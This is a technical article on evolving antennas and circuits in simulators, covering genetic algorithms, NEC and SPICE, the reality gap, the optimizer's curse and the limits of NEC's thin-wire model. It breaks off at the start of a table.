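# Simulator exploitation and the reality gap in evolved circuit and antenna design

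## Designing antennas and circuits by evolutionary search in a simulator

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate designs and makes new ones by varying and recombining the best. Since the 1990s, engineers have used such algorithms to design wire antennas and analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages. In both fields, a simulator predicts how each candidate would behave, and a fitness function turns that prediction into a score. Engineers usually build only the highest-scoring design, after the search ends. Because its score is based on simulated behavior, the design may work badly or not at all when built.

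### One generation of the loop

Evolutionary antenna design usually uses the genetic algorithm, devised by John Holland, which stores each design as a string of numbers, by analogy with a chromosome. Linden's *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* (1997) works through a run small enough to follow by hand. The antenna has two parallel wires. A signal drives the front wire, while the back wire is not connected to anything and acts as a reflector. The search varies only the reflector's length, from zero to four wavelengths, and its distance from the front wire, from 0.05 to 2 wavelengths, to send as much power as possible straight ahead.

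The first step is to encode each antenna as a string of binary digits. Linden used seven digits for the reflector's length and seven for its distance, so fourteen digits specify a whole antenna. Seven digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 127, and that number sets where the quantity lies within its range. For example, the string 0010000 0000110 holds the numbers 16 and 6. It stands for a reflector that is 4 × 16/127, or about 0.504, wavelengths long, at a distance of 0.05 + 1.95 × 6/127, or about 0.14, wavelengths.

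The run began with twenty random strings. For each string, the program wrote an input file describing the antenna, ran the simulator and read the forward gain, which was the entire score in this simple case. The first generation scored between 2.59 and 5.40 decibels. The ten best strings survived unchanged, and ten children replaced the rest. Each child combined the front part of one survivor with the back part of another (crossover), and the program then made seven random single-digit flips among the children (mutation). One child joined the first eleven digits of the second-best string, which had scored 5.39, to the last three of the tenth-best, which had scored 3.85. After a mutation flipped its seventh digit, this child scored 5.47, more than any antenna in the first generation.

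The cycle then repeated. The run reached 7.16 decibels in the twelfth generation, after 146 simulations, with the string decoded above. It ended after 161 simulations, when the ten survivors had become identical. Two more runs with the same settings stalled at 5.95 and 6.78 decibels. One had converged on a reflector almost three times too long, a design better than its near neighbours but well short of the best. Physics enters the procedure only through the number the simulator returns.

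The loop has changed little since. In *ECLIPSE*, Foreback, Weiler and colleagues (2026) describe software for evolving space hardware in which one kind of module encodes and mutates designs, another runs an outside simulator and computes the score, and a third manages the population.

### What antenna designers ask for

Gain compares the power an antenna sends in some direction with the power it would send there if it spread the same total evenly over all directions. If S is the power per unit area at distance r, and P the total power fed in, then

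gain = S / (P / 4πr²).

Engineers express an antenna's gain in dBi, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the power it radiates in a given direction and the power that an antenna radiating evenly in all directions would send there from the same input. A gain of 3 dBi means about twice the power of the even radiator, and 20 dBi means a hundred times. A radiation pattern is a plot of gain against direction. A designer wants one strong main lobe and weak side lobes for a link between two fixed points. A ground antenna that must work with satellites anywhere above the horizon should have nearly the same gain over the whole hemisphere.

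Polarization describes whether a wave's electric field moves along a fixed line (linear) or rotates (circular). A linearly polarized antenna picks up only half the power of a circularly polarized wave, and none of the power of a linearly polarized wave at right angles to its own polarization. Linden explains that circular polarization suits satellite links below about 3 gigahertz because the ionosphere can rotate a linearly polarized wave out of alignment with the receiving antenna.

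Then there is the match between the antenna and its cable. Each has an impedance, its opposition to alternating current, and where the two impedances differ part of the signal reflects back down the cable. The outgoing and returning waves interfere, so the voltage is high at some points along the cable and low at others. The voltage standing wave ratio, VSWR, is the highest voltage divided by the lowest. If a fraction ρ of the voltage returns,

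VSWR = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ),

which makes 1 a perfect match. At a VSWR of 3, half the voltage and a quarter of the power come back. Linden gives 3 as adequate for many low-power uses and asks for less than 2 or 1.5 where power matters. All these properties drift with frequency, so a designer also specifies a bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which they must stay within limits.

The kind of genetic algorithm Linden used requires a single score for each antenna, so he usually combined the separate measures in a weighted sum. He warned that the search improves only the characteristics included in the formula. If the formula omits VSWR, for example, an antenna with an excellent radiation pattern but a very poor impedance match can score highest.

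### What circuit designers ask for

A circuit has a topology, meaning which components it contains and how they connect, and a sizing, meaning the numerical values of those components. Adjusting the sizing of a known circuit is a search over a list of numbers, much like the antenna example. Searching over topology is harder because candidates differ in how many parts they have. Koza, Bennett and colleagues evolved both together in *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (1999). In genetic programming, the candidates are small computer programs. Here, each program builds a circuit from a bare fragment by inserting components, setting values and altering connections. Crossover swaps a branch of one program for a branch of another, so a child can have more components than either parent.

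The six circuits that Koza and colleagues obtained in this way illustrate what a specification can contain. A lowpass filter must pass low frequencies and block high ones, and a highpass filter must do the opposite, so both are scored on their output at many frequencies. A frequency discriminator must distinguish signals of different frequencies. A 60-decibel amplifier must multiply a voltage by a thousand. One circuit had to produce the square root of its input, and another to steer a robot in the least possible time. Practical specifications usually also cover behaviour over time, such as how quickly the output settles after a sudden change in the input.

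### NEC, SPICE and the cost of a candidate

Most evolved wire antennas have been scored with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, or NEC, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The code has been in use since about 1975, according to the validation manual for its fifth version (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2020). Linden used version 2. Its input is a text file that gives the end points and radius of each wire, the number of short straight segments to divide it into, the place where the signal enters (the feed), the frequency, the type of ground and the directions of interest. NEC solves a system of equations for the current on every segment, then uses the currents to calculate the impedance at the feed and a table of gain and polarization by direction. Linden's program computed the VSWR from the impedance. One of his files describes seven wires at 1,600 megahertz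 above an infinite, perfectly conducting ground, which no real antenna has. The code also accepts metal surfaces, added components and imperfect ground, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NEC2. Method of Moments Antenna Modeling Code*.

SPICE is a family of circuit simulators that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Its input, a netlist, gives each component's type and value and the numbered junctions its terminals connect to. For a transistor, the netlist also refers to a model, a set of equations and parameters for that type of device. The user can request one or more of the steady voltages under constant inputs, the response over a range of frequencies, and the waveforms over a period of time. SPICE then calculates the voltages at the junctions and the currents between them. A plain netlist contains no geometry, so SPICE treats each connection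 as a perfect conductor with no length unless the designer adds something to represent the wire.

Linden estimated that an evolutionary search needs a few thousand simulations per antenna. In 1997, simulating a model with fewer than 100 segments took under 20 seconds, so three thousand simulations fitted into a day. Genetic programming needs far more. Koza's group used populations in the hundreds of thousands, which over a few tens of generations require millions of SPICE runs. Testing physical antennas instead would mean cutting, bending and soldering each candidate, then measuring its pattern in a chamber with radio-absorbing walls. Evolution in hardware is possible where the hardware can rearrange itself. In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) evolved a four-legged robot with motorised leg lengths without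 a simulator, but each experiment allowed only 192 trials.

Even simulation can be too slow. One evaluation in the physics codes that Foreback and colleagues connect to their software takes seconds to hours, and occasionally days, so they ran each case study only once. Slow evaluations push designers toward rougher models. Linden argued that a genetic algorithm needs a correct ranking of candidates more than accurate absolute figures, and he divided his wires into so few segments that his models came close to violating NEC's assumptions. He lost a few percent of accuracy, but careful checks later showed that the winners were rarely much worse than their scores. His argument depends, however, on the errors being similar for all candidates. If the error is large for some shapes and small for others, the ranking itself goes wrong.

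### The first evolved antennas and circuits

Computer optimization of antenna shapes predates genetic algorithms. Before 1985, Landstorfer and Sacher had optimized the bends in single wires, though the computers of the time limited them to flat shapes and to starting from a straight wire. In a 1997 literature review, Linden counted roughly 70 papers since 1990 on optimizing electromagnetic designs. Only 29 concerned antennas, and 18 of those dealt with arrays, where a typical task was choosing which elements to leave out of a regular grid.

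Linden gave the algorithm more freedom over the antenna itself and had the results built and measured. His Yagi antennas, the row-of-rods type used for rooftop television, had about 1 decibel more gain than conventional ones. The gain of a second design, a vertical wire with a folded loop attached, varied by only 0.4 decibels on average over the hemisphere. The third, the crooked-wire antenna, consisted of several straight wires joined end to end at angles the algorithm chose, without a prior theory of how the antenna would work.

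Koza's group began evolving circuits with the SPICE simulator in the mid-1990s. In 1999, Koza and colleagues wrote that no general automated technique had previously produced a circuit from a high-level statement of its behaviour.

### The reality gap and simulator exploitation

The term "reality gap" became common in evolutionary robotics, where researchers evolved controllers in simulation and loaded them into real machines, but its meaning varies. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) applies it to any difference between something simulated and its real counterpart. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) use it only for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and call the difference in one controller's score the "performance gap". Nygaard and colleagues use it for the discrepancy in measured performance, and this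 narrower sense is the useful one for antennas and circuits. If a design scores S in the simulator and B when built, its reality gap is S − B.

On this definition, the gap is a property of a design and a simulator together. The same version of NEC can be nearly exact for one antenna and badly wrong for another. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly note that no robot simulator is perfect, but a controller can still transfer if it is insensitive to the differences between simulation and reality. They define their performance gap as an absolute value, which hides the sign. The sign matters here because an antenna that works better than predicted is welcome.

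Simulator exploitation occurs when a search settles on designs that score well only because of an error or omission in the simulator. The term doesn't imply intent, since the algorithm receives only scores. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey give an early and very clear example in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot that had to cover ground without hitting anything. In a simulation without noise, one controller scored well by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which kept it circling the room indefinitely. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, and it ran into objects because the controller was blind on one side, a defect that the perfectly repeated path had hidden in simulation.

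Too much noise also caused failures. With twice the realistic amount, evolution produced a light-seeking controller that moved forward only when random fluctuations pushed both of its sensor readings above a threshold. The real robot, which had smaller fluctuations, jittered from side to side and made little progress.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one phenomenon and calls it inevitable when a powerful optimizer trains inside a learned simulator. For antennas, the two terms need to be distinguished, because a gap can exist with no search to exploit it. The claim of inevitability also needs qualifying, because measurements confirmed designs that Linden had evolved in a simulator. Such searches typically take a few thousand NEC simulations.

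### Telling exploitation from other surprises

An ordinary modelling error affects designs whether or not a search produced them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NEC, v5.0*, the download page for the latest version of the code, lists a since-corrected bug that gave incorrect gain for models driven by a current source. The bug would have applied equally to a textbook antenna and an evolved one modelled that way. Such an error leads to exploitation only when a search can improve its results by moving toward designs whose scores the error inflates.

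A small antenna can in principle have very high gain, known as supergain, if strong fields store a lot of energy close to its wires. Perfectly conducting wires in a simulation lose none of that energy as heat. Real metal has resistance, which turns the stored energy into heat and makes gain beyond a modest level unattainable. A search for small, high-gain antennas with lossless wires therefore favors designs that score well only because the simulation omits resistance. Linden had this kind of hazard in mind when he warned of designs that "simulate well but are not physically feasible".

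Other designs fail because they cannot be built precisely enough, even though the simulator is right about them. An antenna with a bandwidth below 1 percent may perform exactly as predicted if its dimensions are exact, but an error of half a percent in its size moves its best frequency out of the band. For a wire a quarter of a wavelength long at 1,600 megahertz, half a percent is less than a quarter of a millimetre, which is hard to achieve when bending wire by hand. A more accurate simulator would give the design the same high score, but a few simulations with slightly altered dimensions would expose the problem. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* also distinguishes robustness from accuracy, since robustness to small changes does not by itself establish agreement with reality.

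Some evolved designs look wrong but work. Linden's seven-wire antenna resembles a bent paper clip, stands less than 9 centimetres high and has no symmetry that would help an engineer explain it. It had to provide circular polarization and cover the whole sky evenly, which conventional designs of the time did with extra circuitry to shift the phase of the signal. Linden's antenna did it with a single feed at its base, and its computed gain varied by less than 4 decibels. His co-author Ed Altshuler did much of the fabrication and measurement for the project, and measurements of the finished antenna confirmed the simulation.

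## Why picking the best of many simulated designs favours simulator errors

Suppose a workshop could build every candidate exactly as specified. The reality gap S − B would then consist entirely of simulator error, and each score would be the sum of two parts:

S = B + E

A design's simulated score S is its true performance B plus the simulator's error E, which is positive when the simulator overrates the design. The search ranks candidates by S and has no access to B or E separately. A candidate can reach the top through good performance, a favourable error or both, so the errors of top candidates are larger on average than those of the population they came from. This holds even when the simulator is right on average.

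### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate, but the same arithmetic applies to antennas. Suppose three designs have the same true gain, and the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 dB, so that about two thirds of them lie within 1 dB of zero. A design picked before the simulation will on average perform as predicted. The highest-scoring of the three will on average fall short of its prediction by 0.85 dB, and the highest-scoring of ten such designs by 1.54 dB.

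Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not depend on the bell curve. Call the highest-scoring design the winner and the one with the highest true performance the best. Then

S(winner) − B(winner) ≥ S(winner) − B(best) ≥ S(best) − B(best).

The winning design's simulated score is at least as high as that of the truly best design, and its true performance is no higher. The simulator's error, meaning simulated score minus true performance, is therefore at least as large for the winner as for the best design. If errors average zero at every level of true performance, the error on the best design also averages zero. The winner's average error then cannot be negative, and it is positive if errors ever put another design ahead of the best one.

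The curse weakens as the designs become easier to tell apart. With three designs spaced 1 dB apart and the same errors as before, the truly best design is picked 73 percent of the time and the average shortfall is 0.54 dB. At a spacing of 2 dB, the shortfall is 0.21 dB. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

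Simulating a design again does not reduce the simulator's error. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, distinguish noise, which an engineer can reduce by averaging repeated evaluations, from the error of an approximate model, which is the same at every evaluation of the same design. NEC likewise returns the same wrong gain every time it reads the same input file. The chance in the optimizer's curse therefore comes from which designs the search happens to try.

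### How much of the winner's advantage is error

If B and E are independent and both follow normal distributions, a simple formula divides the winner's apparent advantage over the average design between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies it to learned rewards in AI. The share that is error is

Var(E) / (Var(B) + Var(E)),

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. The denominator is the variance of the scores, since the variances of independent quantities add.

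If true performance varies among random designs with a standard deviation of 1 dB, and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 dB, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 dB. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.3 dB above the average design. Error accounts for 0.25/1.25, or one fifth, of the variance in scores and on average the same share of the winner's advantage, so about 0.9 dB of the advantage is error and 3.4 dB is real.

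An engineer who builds this winner will probably be disappointed, even though it is only 0.4 dB worse than the design a perfect simulator would have picked, which would be 3.85 dB above average. That loss is less than half the shortfall the engineer measures. A longer search would still find a better design. With a million random designs instead of 10,000, the winner's error would grow from 0.9 to 1.1 dB, but its true advantage would grow from 3.4 to about 4.4 dB.

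### Rare large errors

Simulators are often accurate for most designs and badly wrong for a few, so their errors don't follow a bell curve. If the numbers above stay the same but the simulator also overrates one random design in 1,000 by 10 dB, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten overrated designs. The chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. A typical overrated design scores 10 dB above average, while the best of the others reaches only 4.3 dB, so the winner is almost surely overrated. On average, the winner scores 11.7 dB above the average design but is actually only 1.3 dB better.

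The table shows the same calculation for searches of different lengths.

| Random designs scored | Chance of at least one overrated design | Winner's true advantage without the fault | Winner's true advantage with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.2 dB | 2.0 dB |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.9 dB | 1.2 dB |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 3.4 dB | 1.3 dB |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 3.9 dB | 2.2 dB |

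When the simulator has the fault, lengthening the search from 100 designs to 1,000 produces a worse antenna. Results partly recover in even longer searches because every overrated design gets the same 10 dB bonus. Once a search includes many overrated designs, the bonus cancels out between them, and the search picks the one that is best in other respects.

If simulator errors come in all sizes, true performance may never recover as selection becomes stricter. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If such an error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected designs falls back to the population average as the required score rises. This happens because a very high score then usually comes from an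 extreme error and an ordinary true value. If independent errors have thin enough tails, true value instead keeps rising with the score until it reaches its own limit. Antenna gains and simulator outputs have ceilings, so for them the theorems describe a tendency over the range that a search can reach.

An ordinary accuracy check would probably miss the fault in the example. The fault adds only 0.01 dB to the average error, and a test of 100 random designs would have a 90% chance of including none of the overrated ones. The variance formula also underestimates the winner's error. The fault raises the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to just 0.59 dB, so the formula would predict an error of about 1.2 dB in the winner, when the actual error is 10.3 dB.

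Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically and adjusting them toward prior expectations. In the bell-curve example, that means cutting the winner's apparent advantage by a fifth, which gives the right answer on average. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions the user may have no way of knowing. Someone unaware of the rare fault would cut 11.7 dB by a fifth and still expect more than 9 dB.

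Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found a similar failure in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They created artificial data on refugees looking for work, in which no way of assigning people to cities could beat random assignment. A standard method fitted a predictive model, chose the assignment the model rated highest and used the same model to estimate the benefit. It reported employment gains of around 60 percent. Their mathematical examples show that this can happen even when the model is accurate on past data and stable when refitted, because the optimized choices lie where those data are sparse.

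### What evolution adds to random sampling

In a random sample, the fraction of overrated designs stays at one in 1,000 however long the sampling continues. Evolution increases that fraction because an overrated design outranks almost everything else, survives and becomes a parent. If its children inherit the feature that causes the simulator's error, they outrank their competitors too. If the number of overrated designs doubled each generation, they would grow from one in 1,000 to the entire population in ten generations.

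After that, selection compares overrated designs with one another, and the search can move further into the region where the simulator is wrong. A mutation that adds half a decibel of error raises the score as much as one that adds half a decibel of real gain. Physics limits the real gain, so late in a long run, errors may be the easier way to raise the score further. Jin warns in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that a search guided only by an approximate model is very likely to settle on a "false optimum", a design that is best for the model but not for the function it approximates.

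Robot experiments come closest to a controlled test of this account. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods*, evolved neural networks to control a swarm of 20 small robots in five tasks, then ran them on real robots. Their control was a random walk, which no search had optimized. It performed about equally well in simulation and reality, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably faithful. The evolved networks clearly beat the random walk in simulation, but on real robots they were at most marginally better. Some of that drop may have come from the robots crowding together, where the simulated friction was least accurate, rather than from selection itself.

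Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of search length by evolving controllers to gather 20 robots on one of two black spots. They saved the best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations in each of 30 runs. Between generations 64 and 256, performance improved in simulation but declined on the real robots, which they call "overdesign". The experiment shows that a longer search can worsen performance on real robots, but it covered only one task and one design method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

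Evolution does not always find a simulator's faults. A run may converge before it reaches one, and a faulty region may be so small that almost every mutation leads out of it. Linden's example run took 161 simulations. If a fault affected one in 1,000 designs, 161 random designs would have only a 15 percent chance of including an affected one.

### Larger design spaces and bounded errors

Giving a search more freedom usually adds designs unlike any that people have used to check the simulator. Hasselmann and colleagues also tested a method that could only assemble controllers from a fixed set of hand-written behaviours. It used the same simulator and number of simulation runs as the neural networks, but its controllers lost less performance on the real robots and performed much better there than the networks did.

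In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) measured how the gap changes with a design's complexity. Their simulator treated a flapping wing as a row of flat, elastically joined blades. They built 13 evolved wings and measured their lift. Up to a certain combination of wing length and number of blades, most of the wings roughly matched or exceeded their predicted lift. Beyond it, the predictions were badly wrong. The five wings with a predicted lift above 10 grams produced between 1.8 and 4.5 grams. Rosser and colleagues suggest that small errors in the individual blades compound. Since predicted lift rose with complexity, selecting for it favoured the wings whose lift was predicted least accurately.

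*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift in aircraft wing design. In one run, an AI agent optimized the lift-to-drag ratio using a fast learned model, which predicted 32.8 for the first wing and 35.7 for the second. Detailed flow simulations gave 32.1 and 33.2, so the model's overestimate grew from 0.7 to about 2.5 in one step. Yang and colleagues explain that the model's errors vary most for designs far from its training data, and that optimization pushes designs in that direction.

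These problems are less severe if the simulator's errors have a small upper limit. Suppose the simulator is never wrong by more than e decibels in either direction for any design the search can reach. The winner's true performance is then at least S(winner) − e. Because the winner has the highest simulated score, this is at least S(best) − e, which is at least B(best) − 2e. The winner is therefore at most 2e worse than the best design scored, however many designs the search scores. If no error exceeds 0.5 dB, the loss cannot exceed 1 dB. This explains how Linden's coarse models could still lead to antennas that worked. However, the guarantee requires a limit on the largest error, which a small average error does not provide.

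### Correlated errors and underrated designs

The calculations above treat each design's error as a separate draw, but similar designs tend to have similar errors. An error common to all candidates doesn't change their ranking. If an idealized ground plane makes the prediction for every antenna 1 dB too high, the same antenna still wins. Smith and Winkler therefore expect positively correlated errors to reduce the disappointment. In random sampling, errors shared within families of similar designs also mean fewer independent chances of a large error. In evolution, however, this similarity is a hazard because children can inherit their parents' errors.

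Errors can also depend on true performance. With the supergain antennas described earlier, for example, the simulator flatters designs that are poor in reality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that, for normally distributed quantities, the rise in true value depends on the covariance of true value and error. With Cov for that covariance, the real share of an apparent advantage is

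(Var(B) + Cov) / (Var(B) + Var(E) + 2 Cov).

Cov is negative when the simulator's errors tend to favour worse designs. If Cov is below −Var(B), the real share is also negative, and designs with higher scores tend to be worse. This can happen only if the errors vary more than true performance does.

The winner's shortfall also gives no information about good designs that the simulator underrated, because nobody builds them. Rosser and colleagues could identify some of these underrated designs because they built wings with a range of trade-offs between lift, driving power and torque. The wing that produced the most lift in reality, 10.1 grams, had the lowest predicted lift of the 13, at 2.9 grams, so a search for lift alone would have discarded it.

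## How antenna simulators model thin wires and when the model fails

Most of NEC's large errors come from a few features of a design's shape, such as a sharp bend, two wires that almost touch or a badly divided feed region. In these places, the code's simplified model of a wire no longer matches the metal.

### From the electric field to the current

In NEC, an antenna is a set of wires with a voltage applied at the feed. The voltage drives current along the wires. The current, and the charge that collects where the current changes, produce an electric field that acts on every other part of the antenna. A perfect conductor cannot sustain an electric field along its surface, because charge would move until the field was gone. At every point on the wire, the field from the currents must therefore cancel the applied field. Burke and Poggio (1981), in *Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC)*,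 turn this condition into an equation for the unknown current I:

E(s) = (jη / 4πk) ∫ I(s′) [k² cos α − ∂²/∂s∂s′] (e^(−jkR) / R) ds′

E(s) is the applied field along the wire at position s, which is zero everywhere except at the feed. The integral adds up the effect of the current at every other position s′. R is the distance between the two positions, and α is the angle between the wire's directions at them. The constant k is 2π divided by the wavelength λ, η is the impedance of free space (about 377 ohms), and j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of phase. The factor e^(−jkR)/R describes a wave that weakens and lags with distance. The first term in the square brackets gives the field due to the alternating current, and the second gives the field due to the accumulated charge.

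The thin-wire approximation leaves this equation with only one unknown, the current along the wire. Current in a real wire flows near the surface, can run around the wire as well as along it, and can be stronger on one side. Burke and Poggio ignore any current running around the wire and assume that the lengthwise current is equally strong on all sides. They treat this current as a filament on the wire's axis and check the field only in the lengthwise direction. These assumptions are reasonable if the wire's radius a is much smaller than both the wavelength and the wire's length.

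Since the current runs along the axis and NEC-2 checks the field at the surface, two positions on the same straight wire are separated by

R = √((s − s′)² + a²).

R is never smaller than a, so the factor 1/R stays finite even when s = s′. With this R, e^(−jkR)/R is called the thin-wire kernel. NEC-2 also has an optional extended kernel, which treats the current as spread evenly around the wire's surface and includes the first correction for the wire's thickness.

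### From the current to impedance and gain

A computer cannot solve for the current at infinitely many positions, so the moment method replaces it with a finite list of unknowns. NEC-2 divides each wire into short straight segments. On segment n, whose center is at s_n, it writes the current as

I(s) = A_n + B_n sin k(s − s_n) + C_n cos k(s − s_n).

Conditions at the two ends of the segment determine two of the three constants. At a junction, as much current must flow in as flows out, and the charge on the wires that meet there must match. At a free end, the current falls almost to zero. This leaves one unknown amplitude per segment, which multiplies a basis function, a hump of current that peaks on its own segment and falls off across the segments connected to it.

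An antenna with N segments needs N equations. NEC-2 obtains them by requiring the fields to cancel at one match point per segment, at its center, and it leaves the field between match points unchecked. Multiplying each field by the length of its segment gives a voltage, and the equations become

ZI = V, that is, Z_m1 I_1 + Z_m2 I_2 + … + Z_mN I_N = V_m for every segment m.

I_n is the amplitude of basis function n, and V_m is the voltage applied to segment m. This voltage is zero except at the feed. Z_mn is the voltage needed at segment m to cancel the field that one unit of basis function n produces there. The antenna's shape affects the calculation only through the matrix Z. Solving the equations for N segments takes about N³/3 multiplications, so doubling the number of segments makes this step take eight times as long.

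The impedance at the feed is the applied voltage divided by the current there. To find the radiation pattern, NEC adds up the waves from all segments in each direction, allowing for their different delays. To turn the pattern into gain, NEC divides by the input power, which it calculates from the voltage and current at the feed. An error at the feed therefore changes the gain in every direction. If the computed input power is 20 percent too low, the gain comes out about 1 dB too high, even if the shape of the pattern is right.

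### Rules for a valid model

Linden collected NEC-2's limits in an appendix to his thesis. Most concern the length of a segment, Δ. It should be at most a tenth of a wavelength, because NEC computes one current amplitude per segment and cannot resolve changes over distances shorter than a segment. Segments of up to a fifth of a wavelength may be acceptable where the current is weak and varies smoothly. The user's guide, *NEC-2 Manual, Part III* (1996), recommends a twentieth or less in critical regions of an antenna.

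Segments can also be too short for the wire's thickness. Linden gives a minimum length of twice the radius for 1 percent accuracy and half the radius for reasonable results, but these figures apply to the extended kernel. With the ordinary kernel, according to Burke and Poggio, a segment must be more than eight times as long as the radius to keep the error below 1 percent. The user's guide notes that this error refers to the field of a single segment, and that users have obtained reasonable currents with segments as short as about twice the radius. The stricter limit of eight times the radius is the relevant one for crooked antennas, because NEC-2 uses the ordinary kernel at every bend even when the extended kernel is switched on. *Notes on antenna simulation using NEC-2* (Spanish Amateur Radio Union Magazine, 2012) lists minimum lengths from different manuals of one, two and four wire diameters,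 or 2, 4 and 8 times the radius.

A separate lower limit on segment length, a thousandth of a wavelength, comes from the formula for the current. Over so short a segment, the cosine term differs from a constant by at most five parts in a million, so its coefficient C_n is hard to distinguish numerically from the constant term A_n.

Other rules concern how segments lie relative to one another:

- The center of one segment must not lie inside another. The thin-wire formula describes the field outside a wire, and the user's guide calls the results of such overlaps meaningless.
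- Segments connect only at their ends. If two wires cross midway, NEC lets no current pass between them, although real bare wires would make contact.
- Close parallel wires need segments of equal length, lined up side by side. Otherwise a match point on one wire can sit opposite a junction on the other and pick up a local disturbance in the field.

The feed needs extra care because NEC-2 applies the voltage as a uniform field over one segment. If the neighboring segments have a different length, the field spreads differently and the actual voltage differs from the specified one, but NEC still uses the specified voltage to compute impedance and input power. Burke (2019), in *NEC-5 Validation Manual*, tested this on a dipole, a straight wire fed at its center, using NEC-4, a later version that feeds antennas the same way. Changing only the length of the feed segment gave a wrong impedance,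 and the error was larger when the feed segment was shorter than its neighbors. Giving the two adjacent segments the same length as the feed segment reduced the error but did not remove it.

### Why finer division can make the answer worse

With the thin-wire kernel, shorter segments make the answer more accurate, as finer division does in most numerical work, but only until the segments become short compared with the wire's radius.

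An error in the computed current can reverse direction from each segment to the next. The fields of neighboring segments then almost cancel at distances much greater than the segment length Δ. At the match points, which are one wire radius a from the filament, the field of this alternating current shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−πa/Δ). This factor is 0.04 when a segment is as long as the radius, and less than four millionths when it is a quarter of the radius. Because an alternating current then has almost no effect on the equations, it can take an enormous alternating current to correct even a tiny mismatch at the match points. The problem is less severe with the exact equation, because the current flows on the same surface where the field has to vanish.

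Burke shows the effect on a dipole half a wavelength long with a radius of a hundredth of a wavelength. With a filament kernel, the computed current at the feed becomes absurdly large once the segments are shorter than about 0.16 times the radius, at roughly 300 segments. A kernel that spreads the current around the wire's surface gives results that converge smoothly up to 5,000 segments. Corners make the filament kernel fail at longer segment lengths. In a square loop of equally thick wire with sides a tenth of a wavelength long, it fails when segments are about as long as the radius, or ten to a side.

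### A worked example at 8.47 gigahertz

At 8.47 gigahertz the wavelength is about 35.4 millimetres. A wire with a radius of 0.32 millimetres has a circumference of 2 millimetres, or 0.057 wavelengths, so it counts as thin. Segments can be at most 3.54 millimetres long. They must be at least 2.56 millimetres long to keep the ordinary kernel's error within 1 percent, as they should at bends.

That leaves a range of one millimetre for the segment length. A straight piece a quarter of a wavelength long, 8.85 millimetres, can have three segments of 2.95 millimetres each. Four segments would be too short, at 6.9 times the radius. But the Spanish magazine recommends at least five segments for a quarter-wavelength wire, which makes each at most 1.77 millimetres long, or 5.5 times the radius. The user's guide's figure for critical regions, a twentieth of a wavelength, is the same length. No division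 of this wire follows all of the advice, so a designer has to choose between segments too long to resolve the current well and segments too short for the standard kernel to be accurate. The extended kernel allows segments down to 0.64 millimetres, but only on straight stretches.

Now let two segments of length Δ meet at an angle θ, where 180 degrees would be a straight wire. The center of one segment is Δ/2 from the joint, and its distance from the other segment's axis is (Δ/2) sin θ. For an acute angle, it therefore lies inside the other wire when

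sin θ < 2a / Δ.

| Segment length | Length divided by radius | Angle below which a segment's center lies inside its neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 3.54 mm | 11.1 | 10° |
| 2.56 mm | 8.0 | 14° |
| 1.77 mm | 5.5 | 21° |
| 0.64 mm | 2.0 | 90° |

Shorter segments would resolve the current near a bend better, but they make the overlap worse. With the shortest segments in the table, even a right-angle bend puts the center of each segment on the surface of the other.

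Problems start before the centers overlap. At a 30-degree bend, the two round wires merge into one piece of metal for about 1.2 millimetres from the joint, a third of the longest allowed segment. NEC still models two separate filaments there. The Spanish magazine gives a stricter rule: the middle thirds of the two segments must not overlap. For this wire, that excludes angles below roughly 31 degrees with 3.54-millimetre segments and below 44 degrees with 2.56-millimetre ones. A search free to choose every angle will try many sharper bends, and some evolved designs break these rules.

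### Close wires and unequal diameters

Models can also fail when every segment has an acceptable length. L. B. Cebik, a radio amateur, ran the same antennas through several codes in the 1990s, including MININEC, a smaller moment-method program with a different formulation. In one test he used a folded dipole, which consists of two close parallel wires joined at the ends, with the feed in the middle of one of them. It makes a good test because a simple formula predicts its impedance. Cebik, in *Notes on Two Limitations of NEC-4*, spaced the wires 76 millimetres apart at 28.5 megahertz and obtained these gains and feed resistances:

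| Wire diameters | MININEC | NEC-2 | NEC-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
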